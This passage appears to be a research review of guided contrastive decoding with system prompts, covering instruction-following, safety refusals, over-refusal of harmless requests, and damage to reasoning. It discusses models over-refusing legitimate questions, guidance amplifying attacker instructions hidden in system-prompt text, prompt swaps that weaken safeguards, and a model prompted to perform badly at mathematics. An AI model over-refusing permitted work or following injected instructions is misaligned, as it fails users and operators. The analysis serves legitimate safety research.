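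| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

All five models improved at γ = 2, by an average of 3.1 points. (A heading in the paper gives the average as 5.2, which doesn't match the paper's table.) At γ = 3, four of the five scored 2.7 to 5.9 points lower than with no guidance. Dong and colleagues suggest that guidance this strong disrupts the model's ability to write coherent, well-structured text, and they recommend starting with γ between 1.5 and 2.

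Llama accounts for more than half of the total gain, and without it the average gain is 1.7 points. Its gain of 8.5 points matches the one Mu and colleagues found for the same model at the same strength (66.6 to 75.1) with a different reference prompt. The replication is reassuring, but both teams' most encouraging results come from this one model. Llama seems to follow its system prompt unusually poorly, so an operator using a different model should expect a smaller gain.

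The wording of the system prompt matters too. Dong and colleagues rewrote the IFEval system prompts in several styles and tested each version with and without guidance. The starting scores match those of Qwen-2.5-7B in the main test.

| Style of system prompt | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List (used in the main test) | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Full sentences | 57.0 | 68.6 |
| Concise | 57.7 | 65.7 |
| Structured | 62.5 | 66.9 |
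| Emphatic | 62.5 | 67.0 |

The main test happened to use the instruction style that gained least. Accuracy varied across styles by about seven points without guidance and by less than four with it. The lowest score with guidance was higher than the best score without it. For an operator who can't test every phrasing of a rule, this consistency may matter more than the average gain.

Their largest improvements came on a different task, refusing questions outside an assistant's field. On that task, some models also began refusing questions they should have answered.

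### Near misses

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a small push can make a difference when a prompt fails. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-chat false statements, such as that the official language of France is English, and told it to answer from the text provided. They then compared the logits of the "faithful" answer, which matched the text, and the answer the model remembered. The prompt often raised the faithful answer's logit substantially but still left it in second place.

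In the French case, the logit for "English" was 7.06 below the logit for "French" without the prompt. The prompt narrowed the gap to 0.52, but the model still answered "French". Under the guided rule, with the unprompted model as the reference, the gap closes in proportion to γ, so we can calculate what strength would have been enough.

| False statement | Gap without the prompt | Gap with the prompt | γ needed to close it |
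|---|---|---|---|
| France's official language is English | 7.06 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| London is in Australia | 13.66 | 4.64 | 1.51 |
| Spain's official language is Arabic | 2.00 | 1.29 | 2.83 |

The French failure was a near miss that almost any guidance would fix. The Spanish failure had the smallest initial gap but needs the most guidance, because the prompt hardly affected the model. It needs a γ of 2.83, close to the strength at which most of Dong and colleagues' models were losing accuracy. If near misses are the easiest failures to fix, that would also explain why guidance does so little for models that already follow their prompts, since they have few near misses left.

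Bi and colleagues use this observation in a method that contrasts a prompt encouraging a behaviour with one discouraging it. They report consistent and substantial improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they measure harmlessness with the SafeEdit benchmark.

### Does the contrast cause the gains?

Guided decoders often add more than a contrast to ordinary decoding. They may also use a plausibility threshold, which discards unlikely tokens and can improve random sampling by itself. Two studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggest that this has misled researchers about how much the contrast helps.

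The methods examined try to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. They run the model a second time on a spoiled input, such as a picture with added noise or a misleading instruction. Subtracting this second prediction from the first is supposed to remove the model's tendency to invent things.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example of how a threshold can improve accuracy without any contribution from the contrast. Asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, a model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The right answer is "No", so random sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven. A threshold of one tenth of the top probability puts the cutoff at 9.12%, which removes "Yes", so the model now always answers correctly.

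The control sampled with the threshold but without the contrast. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. The full methods gained 2.0 points using noisy pictures, 0.9 using misleading instructions, and 1.2 using only the least informative parts of the picture. The threshold alone therefore beat two of the three methods and gave about 70% of the gain from the one using noisy pictures.

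In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to written captions and newer models. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
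| Noisy-picture contrast with threshold | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast made the captions worse than using the threshold alone, and plain greedy decoding produced the best captions. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size. On LLaVA, noise matched to the noisy-picture method scored 51.4, while the real contrast scored 57.2.

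These results don't carry over directly to guided decoding with system prompts. A noisy picture is a crude reference, and there is no reason to expect subtracting it to isolate invented objects, whereas subtracting a default prompt from a safety prompt isolates what the safety prompt changed, more or less by definition. The threshold also can't explain a gain over greedy decoding, because the most likely token always passes it, so adding a threshold alone would leave greedy output unchanged. It therefore can't explain the results of Zhong and colleagues, who used greedy decoding and no threshold, or those of Dong and colleagues, who worked at temperature zero.

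Mu and colleagues did use a threshold, which could explain some of their gains. On S-IFEval, half of the best gain had already appeared at γ = 1.1, where the contrast is very weak. A threshold could produce a jump like that if the baseline sampled at random without one, but so could near misses like the French one. Dong and colleagues found a matching gain when they tested the same model with greedy decoding, so the contrast is the more likely cause.

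The 2023 human study used sampling, and guidance tends to concentrate probability even without a threshold, so voters may have preferred the guided text partly because it was less random. But less random text should also have seemed more relevant to the user, and the vote on relevance was almost even.

A greedy baseline doesn't rule out every artefact, however. Yin and colleagues found that the picture methods sometimes beat greedy decoding by making the model say "Yes" more often. The noisy-picture method raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set of questions where LLaVA said "Yes" too rarely, but it lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% on another set where LLaVA already said "Yes" too often. Forcing the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close raised accuracy on the first set even more, to 89.6%. Bendre and colleagues got a similar result by adding one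 constant to the score for "Yes" on all 9,000 questions, whatever was in the picture.

Refusal tests have the same weakness. DangerousQA, HarmfulQA and AdvBench contain only harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would get full marks, and a blanket push towards "Sorry" could raise scores as much as better judgement would. IFEval is harder to pass this way because no single behaviour satisfies all of its varied tasks. The gains on IFEval are smaller, but they are better evidence that guidance strengthens the particular instruction it is given.

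In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of references, most of Alpaca-7B's gain on CValues didn't depend on what they subtracted. The gain was 3.7 points with the opposite prompt, 2.9 with the nonsense one and 2.6 with an empty one. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that an empty reference did about as well as a handwritten opposite one. The simplest explanation is that most of the gain comes from the safety prompt itself, and almost any reference without it is enough. On SafetyBench, however, an empty reference lowered Alpaca-7B's scores by three to five points.

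### Good and bad instructions alike

The guided rule applies the same way whether an instruction is good or bad. Dong and colleagues describe the method as a multiplier for whatever the prompt contains, and acknowledge that someone could use it to draw harmful output from a model or get around its safeguards. They argue that it amplifies existing behaviour and does not create new kinds of attack, and recommend using it with content filters and access controls.

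A bad system prompt can make a model much less safe even without amplification. When Zhong and colleagues gave Alpaca-13B their opposite prompt under ordinary decoding, its DangerousQA score fell from 71.5 to 18.0. Guidance with the two prompts swapped would push the model further in that direction. Anyone who controls both prompts on an open-weight model could do this, though they could also retrain the model.

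For an honest operator, the more practical risk is that some applications insert poorly checked text into the system prompt, such as documents, customer records or notes from earlier conversations. If the reference prompt leaves that text out, guidance amplifies it, and any instructions an attacker has hidden in it, along with the safety rules. Including the same text in both prompts would stop guidance from amplifying it as a whole, though the model would still read it. Mu and colleagues used the same principle in their reference prompt for the submarine game.

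## Does it make models refuse legitimate requests?

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the instructions permit. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" A model may refuse this question about a video game because it contains the word "kill".

Stronger guidance can make models refuse more legitimate requests. In tests that include such requests, the effect depends heavily on which prompt the operator subtracts. With a default prompt subtracted, one model refused more than half of the requests it was supposed to answer. Subtracting an opposite prompt largely avoids this, but it gives little protection against users who try to trick the model, and it has weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests.

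### Why refusals are easy to amplify

Safety prompts cause some over-refusal even without guidance. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a safety prompt, its average refusal rate on three sets of harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose from 32.6% to 46.4%. The rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 14.8% to 22.7%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell slightly. The prompt could add very little safety because all three models already refused more than 99% of malicious questions without it.

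Guidance amplifies whatever the safety prompt changes, and the prompt often makes a model more likely to refuse harmless questions. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect of the prompt by calculating the perplexity of five stock refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that," as answers to safe questions. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token, so a lower value means a more likely text. For Llama 2 7B, it was 83.0 without a safety prompt and 21.9 with one. The prompt therefore made each token of a refusal about 3.8 times as likely on average, and each extra unit of γ would apply that ratio again. For Vicuna-7B, the ratio was only about 1.3.

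Guidance can turn a small tendency to refuse into a refusal. Suppose a safety prompt raises the chance that a reply to the Call of Duty question opens with "Sorry" from 0.02 to 0.2, and all other replies open with "Sure". Without guidance, the model still answers under greedy decoding. At γ = 2, "Sorry" has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and "Sure" has about 0.65, so the model refuses. Guidance helps when the model would otherwise narrowly fail to refuse a harmful question, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones.

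The rest of a reply usually follows from its opening word, so some safety methods adjust only the start of the reply. One of them, SafeDecoding, shifts the first few tokens towards the predictions of a model with extra safety training, according to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026).

Shi and colleagues also ran the contrast in reverse with a method called Self-CD, which removes part of the difference that a safety prompt makes and corresponds to a γ below 1. They report that it cut refusals of harmless questions by 20% on average with almost no effect on safety. Qi and colleagues tested it on newer models and found a larger loss of safety. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered refusals of harmless questions from 32.6% to 19.9%, but it also lowered refusals of malicious ones from 99.3% to 91.5%. A fixed contrast seems to raise or lower both kinds of refusal together.

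### Assistants that should stay in one field

The most detailed evidence on guidance itself comes from Dong and colleagues, who used the OffTopicEval benchmark. It has 21 restricted roles, such as a medical assistant that should refuse non-medical questions. For each role, they sampled 50 questions inside the field and 50 outside it, or 2,100 in total. They also measured refusals of adversarial out-of-scope questions, which are designed to trick the model into answering.

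The benchmark combines the results in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of permitted questions the model answers, and R is the average of its refusal rates on ordinary and adversarial out-of-scope questions. The table gives the results with a default assistant prompt as the reference. Each cell lists the results for γ = 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Out-of-scope refused | Adversarial refused | Combined score |
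|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3, 36.5, 25.1 | 65.5, 76.2, 86.0 | 35.1, 43.8, 62.2 | 51.8, 45.4, 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8, 83.8, 75.0 | 33.1, 46.5, 59.2 | 44.7, 56.5, 67.3 | 54.1, 63.8, 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4, 79.9, 73.1 | 51.9, 61.3, 78.6 | 17.7, 36.9, 43.2 | 50.2, 60.8, 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9, 72.5, 43.9 | 17.9, 60.6, 80.7 | 1.4, 15.4, 30.4 | 17.6, 49.9, 49.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3, 66.0, 61.0 | 50.3, 75.5, 77.2 | 13.5, 22.5, 29.9 | 45.7, 56.2, 57.1 |

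All five models in the paper's table answered fewer permitted questions each time γ increased. The claim in the paper's discussion of these results that acceptance "remains stable or even increases" is therefore wrong. The paper later acknowledges that this form of guidance often works by making models over-refuse.

The combined score hides much of the increase in refusals of legitimate questions. Llama's score is almost the same at γ = 2 and γ = 3, but it refuses 27% of permitted questions at γ = 2 and 56% at γ = 3. The score also gives legitimate and out-of-scope questions equal weight, whereas most users of a medical assistant presumably ask about medicine. If 95 of every 100 questions were in scope and the other 5 were ordinary out-of-scope ones, Llama would mishandle about 5 of the 100 without guidance, 28 at γ = 2 and 54 at γ = 3. An operator might accept this if answering an out-of-scope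 question could do serious harm, but not if the answer would merely be off topic.

Guidance may help the model tell permitted questions from out-of-scope ones, or it may just make the model more likely to refuse both. A rough check is to subtract the percentage of ordinary out-of-scope questions the model answers from the percentage of permitted questions it answers. For Llama, this gap grows from 17 points to 33 at γ = 2, then falls to 25 at γ = 3. Guidance at γ = 2 therefore made Llama more selective, but raising γ to 3 mostly added refusals. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 11, so guidance made it both less helpful and less selective.

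At γ = 3, Llama answers 44% of permitted questions but 70% of adversarial out-of-scope ones. A user with an honest medical question would be less likely to get an answer than someone trying to trick the assistant into leaving its field. Qwen-2.5-7B and Olmo also answer adversarial questions more often than permitted ones, at all three strengths.

### Subtracting an opposite prompt

Dong and colleagues address over-refusal by subtracting their opposite prompt, the one for an assistant that answers everything, instead of the default prompt. They tried strengths up to γ = 4. Each cell below shows the result at γ = 1, then at γ = 4.

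| Model | Permitted questions answered | Out-of-scope refused | Adversarial refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3, 78.4 | 65.5, 53.4 | 35.1, 26.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8, 93.8 | 33.1, 50.4 | 44.7, 34.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4, 93.6 | 51.9, 67.0 | 17.7, 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9, 96.2 | 17.9, 62.8 | 1.4, 4.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3, 94.4 | 50.3, 54.6 | 13.5, 12.7 |

This is a large improvement for ordinary users. Llama refuses slightly more out-of-scope questions than it did at γ = 2 with the default reference, and it answers 96% of permitted ones, up from 73%. Its selectivity gap is 59 points, up from 33. The other four models answer more permitted questions than they do without guidance.

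The gain disappears when users try to get around the restriction. Llama refuses only 4.8% of adversarial questions, and the other four models refuse fewer of them than they did without guidance. Dong and colleagues write that the benefit of the opposite prompt is particularly evident on these questions, but they report the reverse in their results. A likely reason is that a well-disguised question looks in scope, so the model answers it under both prompts, leaving little difference to amplify.

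Oddly, Qwen-2.5-7B refuses fewer ordinary out-of-scope questions too, so exaggerating the restriction made it more permissive. An operator can't assume a reference prompt will push a model in the intended direction, so they would have to test it on both permitted and forbidden requests.

### The half of XSTest that went unreported

Zhong and colleagues also improved safety by subtracting an opposite prompt. They used XSTest, which can measure over-refusal because it contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, along with 200 unsafe ones for comparison. They describe both sets but report results only for the unsafe questions, so their paper doesn't show how much of the safety gain came from a general increase in refusals.

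Zhong and colleagues checked general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a set of 804 ordinary instructions on which an AI judge compares answers. Guidance raised the win rate from 37.3% to 43.2% for Alpaca-7B and from 48.2% to 52.8% for Vicuna-7B. They suggest that the opposite prompt also produces poor answers to ordinary requests, so subtracting it improves them. This is plausible because the prompt asks for an assistant that is unhelpful and dishonest as well as unsafe.

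However, the same prompt includes an instruction to always answer the question. Subtracting the prompt could therefore both improve ordinary answers and encourage refusals when a question sounds risky. AlpacaEval would mostly measure the first effect, since few everyday instructions resemble the Call of Duty question.

### A retest on newer models

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing results. The researchers reviewed 27 papers on making models safer or more truthful without retraining, and their overview lists only five that measured over-refusal. They then tested eight methods, including Zhong and colleagues' method with its original prompts and settings.

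They conclude that the method avoids excessive refusal. Compared with no system prompt, it raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 9% to 12% and left Llama 2 7B's at 40%. The increase for Mistral is six answers out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

But comparing with the safety prompt alone is more useful. Si and colleagues tested the standard Llama 2 safety prompt separately, and Zhong and colleagues' method uses the same prompt as its instruction, so the middle column below is γ = 1 and the last is γ = 2. All figures are percentages of requests refused.

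| Questions and model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Safety prompt with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Mistral 7B | 67.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| Harmful, Llama 2 7B | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Harmful, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 97.5 | 83.0 |
| Harmful, Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 |
| Harmless, Mistral 7B | 9 | 23 | 12 |
| Harmless, Llama 2 7B | 40 | 91 | 40 |

Refusals fell from the middle column to the last in every row, but they would have risen if guidance had strengthened the safety prompt. Over-refusal stayed low because guidance cancelled much of the prompt's effect, and both Llama 3.1 models became less safe than they were with no system prompt.

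One possible cause is that the opposite prompt made the model more likely to refuse, so subtracting its prediction made refusals less likely. A well-trained model may react this way when told to be unethical, and Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3 models. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9 under the safety prompt and 0.95 under the opposite one, guidance at γ = 2 lowers it to 0.81. This explanation would fit Zhong and colleagues' finding that guidance helped most when the opposite prompt reduced safety the most.

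Randomness may also have contributed, because Zhong and colleagues' rule also doubles the temperature under random sampling. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* cites earlier work in which changing the temperature alone substantially increased harmful answers. Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases as loose as "illegal" and "harmful", which can count a cautious answer as a refusal. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but such miscounting is unlikely to explain a drop of 27 points on the largest model.

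The effect on helpfulness was mixed. Si and colleagues had another AI model score answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 1 to 10. Compared with the safety prompt alone, guidance lowered the score by about 0.7 for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, made no real difference for Llama 3.1 8B, and raised it by 0.8 for Llama 2 7B. The Llama 2 gain may only reflect the removal of the safety prompt's effect, which was so strong that the model refused nine in ten harmless XSTest questions. The gains Zhong and colleagues found on AlpacaEval don't seem to carry over reliably to other models.

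### Making refusals depend on the request

*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeCoDe, a method for vision-language models that uses a noisy picture for the contrast instead of a safety prompt. This amplifies whatever the original picture contributes, which matters because the question "How do I run faster?" is harmless with a picture of a park but not with one of a cliff edge. A second model then judges whether the situation is safe, and the software raises or lowers the scores of refusal words for roughly the first five tokens.

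On Qwen3-VL-32B, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.7% to 6.3%. In chats where the picture made a request unsafe, the share of correct responses rose from 12.8% to 37.0%. Most of the improvement came from the contrast, since the figures without the judge were 6.7% and 37.3%. The judge mattered more when the model had to choose physical actions, where it raised accuracy on unsafe cases from 12.2% to 35.6%. A defensive prompt with no contrast caught 55.4% of the unsafe chats but refused 37.3% of harmless requests.

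These results show that a contrast can reduce both kinds of error when it amplifies evidence about the particular request. They provide little evidence about strengthening an operator's rule, because SafeCoDe doesn't amplify an instruction.

Qi and colleagues try something similar with text alone. Their method, AdaCD, compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" If the most likely token is the same in both cases, and has nearly as high a probability without the prompt, AdaCD makes refusal more likely. Otherwise it makes refusal less likely. Qi and colleagues reason that a model will refuse a truly malicious question with or without the prompt. Across three models, AdaCD lowered refusals of harmless questions by an average of 10.4 percentage points and hardly changed refusals of malicious ones.

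AdaCD relies on the model's default decisions about what to refuse, which were already good in these tests. It is therefore a poor fit for an operator whose rule the model tends to ignore. For example, a model without the operator's prompt would answer a cookery question, so AdaCD would steer a medical assistant towards answering it too.

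## Does it damage reasoning?

Whether a model refuses a request usually depends on its first few tokens, but solving a hard mathematics problem can depend on thousands. Models do better on such problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write very long chains. Guidance acts on every token of the chain, so it has many chances to harm the reasoning.

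In the published tests, contrasting two prompts at a γ of 1.5 to 2 has changed scores by anywhere from a gain of a few points to a loss of eight. At γ = 3, all five models in one comparison lost more than seven points. None of these tests strengthened a safety prompt in a reasoning model, so the effect in that case is unknown.

### Why long chains are exposed

A model can't delete a token it has written, so one changed token can alter much of what follows. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting a single "wait" into the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made another "wait" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions.

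Even rounding errors can change a model's chain of reasoning. Computers round slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered a question by greedy decoding, first with the question alone and then with eight identical copies in a batch. The two answers differed from the 58th token on. Three other batches reproduced the original answer, so the example shows only that this can happen.

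*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how accuracy varies across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, even though every run used greedy decoding. Rounding is as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it, but the result shows that small rounding differences can change an answer. A single greedy run is therefore a poor measure of the effect of guidance.

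Guidance disturbs the predictions far more than rounding does, and it can make a rare mistake common. Suppose that at one step of a sum, the model gives the right digit a probability of 97% with the system prompt and 99.5% with the reference prompt, perhaps because the system prompt interferes slightly with the arithmetic. The remaining 3% and 0.5% go to a single wrong digit. Because the wrong digit is six times as likely with the system prompt, guidance raises its probability from 3% to 16% at γ = 2 and to 54% at γ = 3, where even greedy decoding would choose it. A plausibility threshold of one tenth would prevent this by removing the wrong digit before guidance is applied.

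Longer outputs are also more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose guidance adds an average of one fatal mistake per 100,000 tokens. A 200-token reply would contain one about 0.2% of the time. Reasoning chains can be much longer, and *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B's averaged 12,152 tokens on AIME 2024. At the same rate, a chain of that length would contain a fatal mistake about 11% of the time.

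An error caused by guidance isn't always fatal, because reasoning models check their work and recover from some mistakes. In one of Luo and Chen's examples, the model wrongly excludes a solution, then restores it in a late check. Guidance does lasting damage only if the model doesn't catch the error, or if guidance disrupts the checking too.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on two older chat models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. With mild guidance, more reasoning chains ended in an answer the scoring software could read, and accuracy rose. Accuracy fell when guidance was strong, though the answers stayed readable.

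The software counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so some of the gain from mild guidance may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Formatting is less likely to explain the loss at high strength, because the models still presented their answers properly but got more of them wrong.

Contrasting two models had a clearer benefit. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) subtracted the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from those of larger LLaMA models, using a plausibility threshold of 0.1. The table gives the larger models' accuracy on GSM8K.

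| γ | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 1.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 1.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The largest model gained nearly seven points at γ = 1.25 but lost more than six at γ = 2, so even when the contrast helps, it does so only within a narrow range of γ.

This is weak evidence for guided decoding. A small model reasons worse than a large one, so the difference between their predictions partly reflects reasoning skill, and amplifying it favours tokens that better reasoning would produce. Guided decoding instead compares one model's predictions under two prompts, so most of the model's skill cancels out. The changes a safety instruction makes to those predictions have no particular connection with correct arithmetic.

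O'Brien and Lewis also tested a contrast between prompts, giving the reference copy of the model worked examples with wrong answers to make it reason badly. Subtracting its predictions raised the 65B model's accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%. The wrong examples had not weakened the model enough, since it still scored 41.3% when it followed them. If a prompt written to spoil reasoning produces so little useful contrast, an ordinary safety prompt should produce even less.

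The two-model contrast seemed to do some damage even where it helped. O'Brien and Lewis read the answers to 100 GSM8K questions and found that missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but the contrast also made every model slightly less accurate on a separate set of plain arithmetic problems.

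Factual recall also got worse. On the TriviaQA quiz, the two-model contrast lowered accuracy from 72.2 to 69.9. Guidance with a single model led to a similar loss in Sanchez and colleagues' tests. At γ = 1.5, all four LLaMA models lost 1.5 to 3.3 points on TriviaQA, although they gained on several other benchmarks.

### Guiding every token of a reasoning model

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from a baseline in *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes guiding only some tokens and compares this with guiding all of them at γ = 1.5. In the formula for the baseline, the reference prompt, "OUTPUT ERROR", replaces the whole original prompt, so the reference run includes the reasoning so far but not the problem.

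The table gives accuracy without guidance and then with it. The average covers general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. All these scores come from greedy decoding except those for AIME 2024, which are averages over eight randomly sampled runs.

| Model | Average | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 (sampled) |
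|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7, 65.2 | 29.3, 32.3 | 84.6, 92.4 | 54.2, 48.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8, 67.7 | 52.0, 53.5 | 94.0, 95.8 | 60.0, 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4, 79.4 | 57.1, 57.6 | 96.8, 92.6 | 73.8, 73.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3, 82.5 | 57.6, 60.1 | 96.4, 94.8 | 78.3, 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7, 86.0 | 61.6, 56.6 | 97.0, 94.0 | 79.6, 72.9 |

Qwen3-32B, the strongest model, got worse on all seven scores that make up its average. The loss on GPQA-Diamond is only ten questions and could be chance on its own, but a drop in all seven scores is stronger evidence of a real decline.

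The two smaller Qwen models seem unharmed on average, but both scored lower on MATH500 and offset this with gains on other benchmarks, including programming. Yang and colleagues also timed the 14B model on a different mix of five benchmarks, where its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.3 and the tests took 2.7 times as long. A second pass would only double the time, so the guided reasoning chains may also have been longer.

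DeepSeek-R1-7B seems to be the exception, with a gain of 3.5 points on average and nearly 8 on MATH500. But its unguided score on GPQA-Diamond was 29.3, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Yang and colleagues explain that the model wrote highly repetitive text under greedy decoding. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) notes that the documentation for this family of models, and for Qwen3-32B, recommends sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to prevent endless repetition. Almost any change that interrupted the repetition could have raised the score.

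DeepSeek-R1-7B lost 5.8 points on AIME. Those runs used the recommended sampling, so I'd put more weight on the AIME column than on the rest of the table.

Three of the five models lost between three and seven points, one barely changed and Ling-mini gained five. Each score comes from 240 attempts across 30 problems, so differences of two or three points could be chance. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 16 fewer attempts with guidance than without it. With reasoning chains of about 12,000 tokens, one extra unrecovered mistake per 140,000 tokens would be enough to cause that drop.

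Much stronger contrast severely damages the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues also tested the subtraction form of the rule, which Zhong and colleagues use for safety, on Ling-mini. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0 with half of the reference prediction subtracted to 3.3, or about one problem in 30, with one and a half times the prediction subtracted.

### Confident tokens and uncertain ones

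Yang and colleagues think the harm comes from guiding tokens the model was already sure about. They tested this on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, which scored 73.8% without guidance. They divided its tokens at an entropy of 1.5, about as uncertain as an even choice among four or five tokens. Guiding only the tokens below this threshold lowered the score to 71.7%, while guiding only those above it raised the score to 78.3%.

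Fewer than 2% of the tokens were above the entropy threshold, so the uniform baseline applies nearly all of its guidance to the more confident ones. In a separate test on programming problems, Yang and colleagues found that guidance rarely changed the model's first choice when the model's entropy was low. These findings are compatible, because a reasoning chain has thousands of confident tokens and changing a few of them could ruin it.

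They also describe one problem that Qwen3-8B failed in two different ways. Without guidance, it dropped a term while rewriting a formula. With guidance on every token, it repeatedly claimed that a function covered all the real numbers and then retracted the claim.

The paper calls guidance on low-entropy tokens "inherently detrimental", but the evidence is too weak to support that. The fall from 73.8% to 71.7% is five attempts out of 240. The gain from guiding uncertain tokens is 11 attempts, which is somewhat better evidence. If these two effects were additive, guiding every token would gain 2.5 points, but the uniform baseline lost 0.4. One reason may be that the paper's own method appends "OUTPUT ERROR" to the existing text, while the baseline replaces the prompt with it, so the runs probably didn't share a reference.

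Other researchers have also singled out uncertain tokens. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) proposes a contrast that targets low-confidence tokens in reasoning.

### Telling a model to be good at mathematics

Dong and colleagues tested a system prompt much more like an operator's than "OUTPUT ERROR" is. It told the model to act as a student who is good at mathematics. The reference was the default assistant prompt. The table gives accuracy on questions from GSM8K.

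| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

At γ = 2, the average score falls by 2.3 points, mostly because of Llama. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per model, so the small changes in the other four models amount to only a few answers each. At γ = 3, the average falls by 12.5 points and every model is clearly worse.

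Amplifying an instruction to be good at mathematics makes a model worse at it, a loss that Dong and colleagues call a "steering tax". This is probably because the default assistant is already good at mathematics. The default prompt and the instruction both favour the right answer, so the skill cancels out when guidance amplifies the difference between them. Guidance then exaggerates whatever else the instruction changed, such as making the model sound like a keen student.

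Llama's result should worry operators most. At γ = 2, the model gained 8.5 points on IFEval, the largest improvement in that test, but lost 8 points on arithmetic. An operator who chose the strength by checking only instruction-following would have picked a setting that damaged the model's arithmetic.

The researchers also told the models to act as students who are bad at mathematics, with the aim of lowering their scores. Without guidance, Qwen-2.5-14B mostly did not follow the instruction and got 91% of the questions right, but at γ = 3 it got only 11% right. Guidance can evidently override a model's mathematical ability almost completely when the instruction tells it to do badly.

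### A contrast that left accuracy intact

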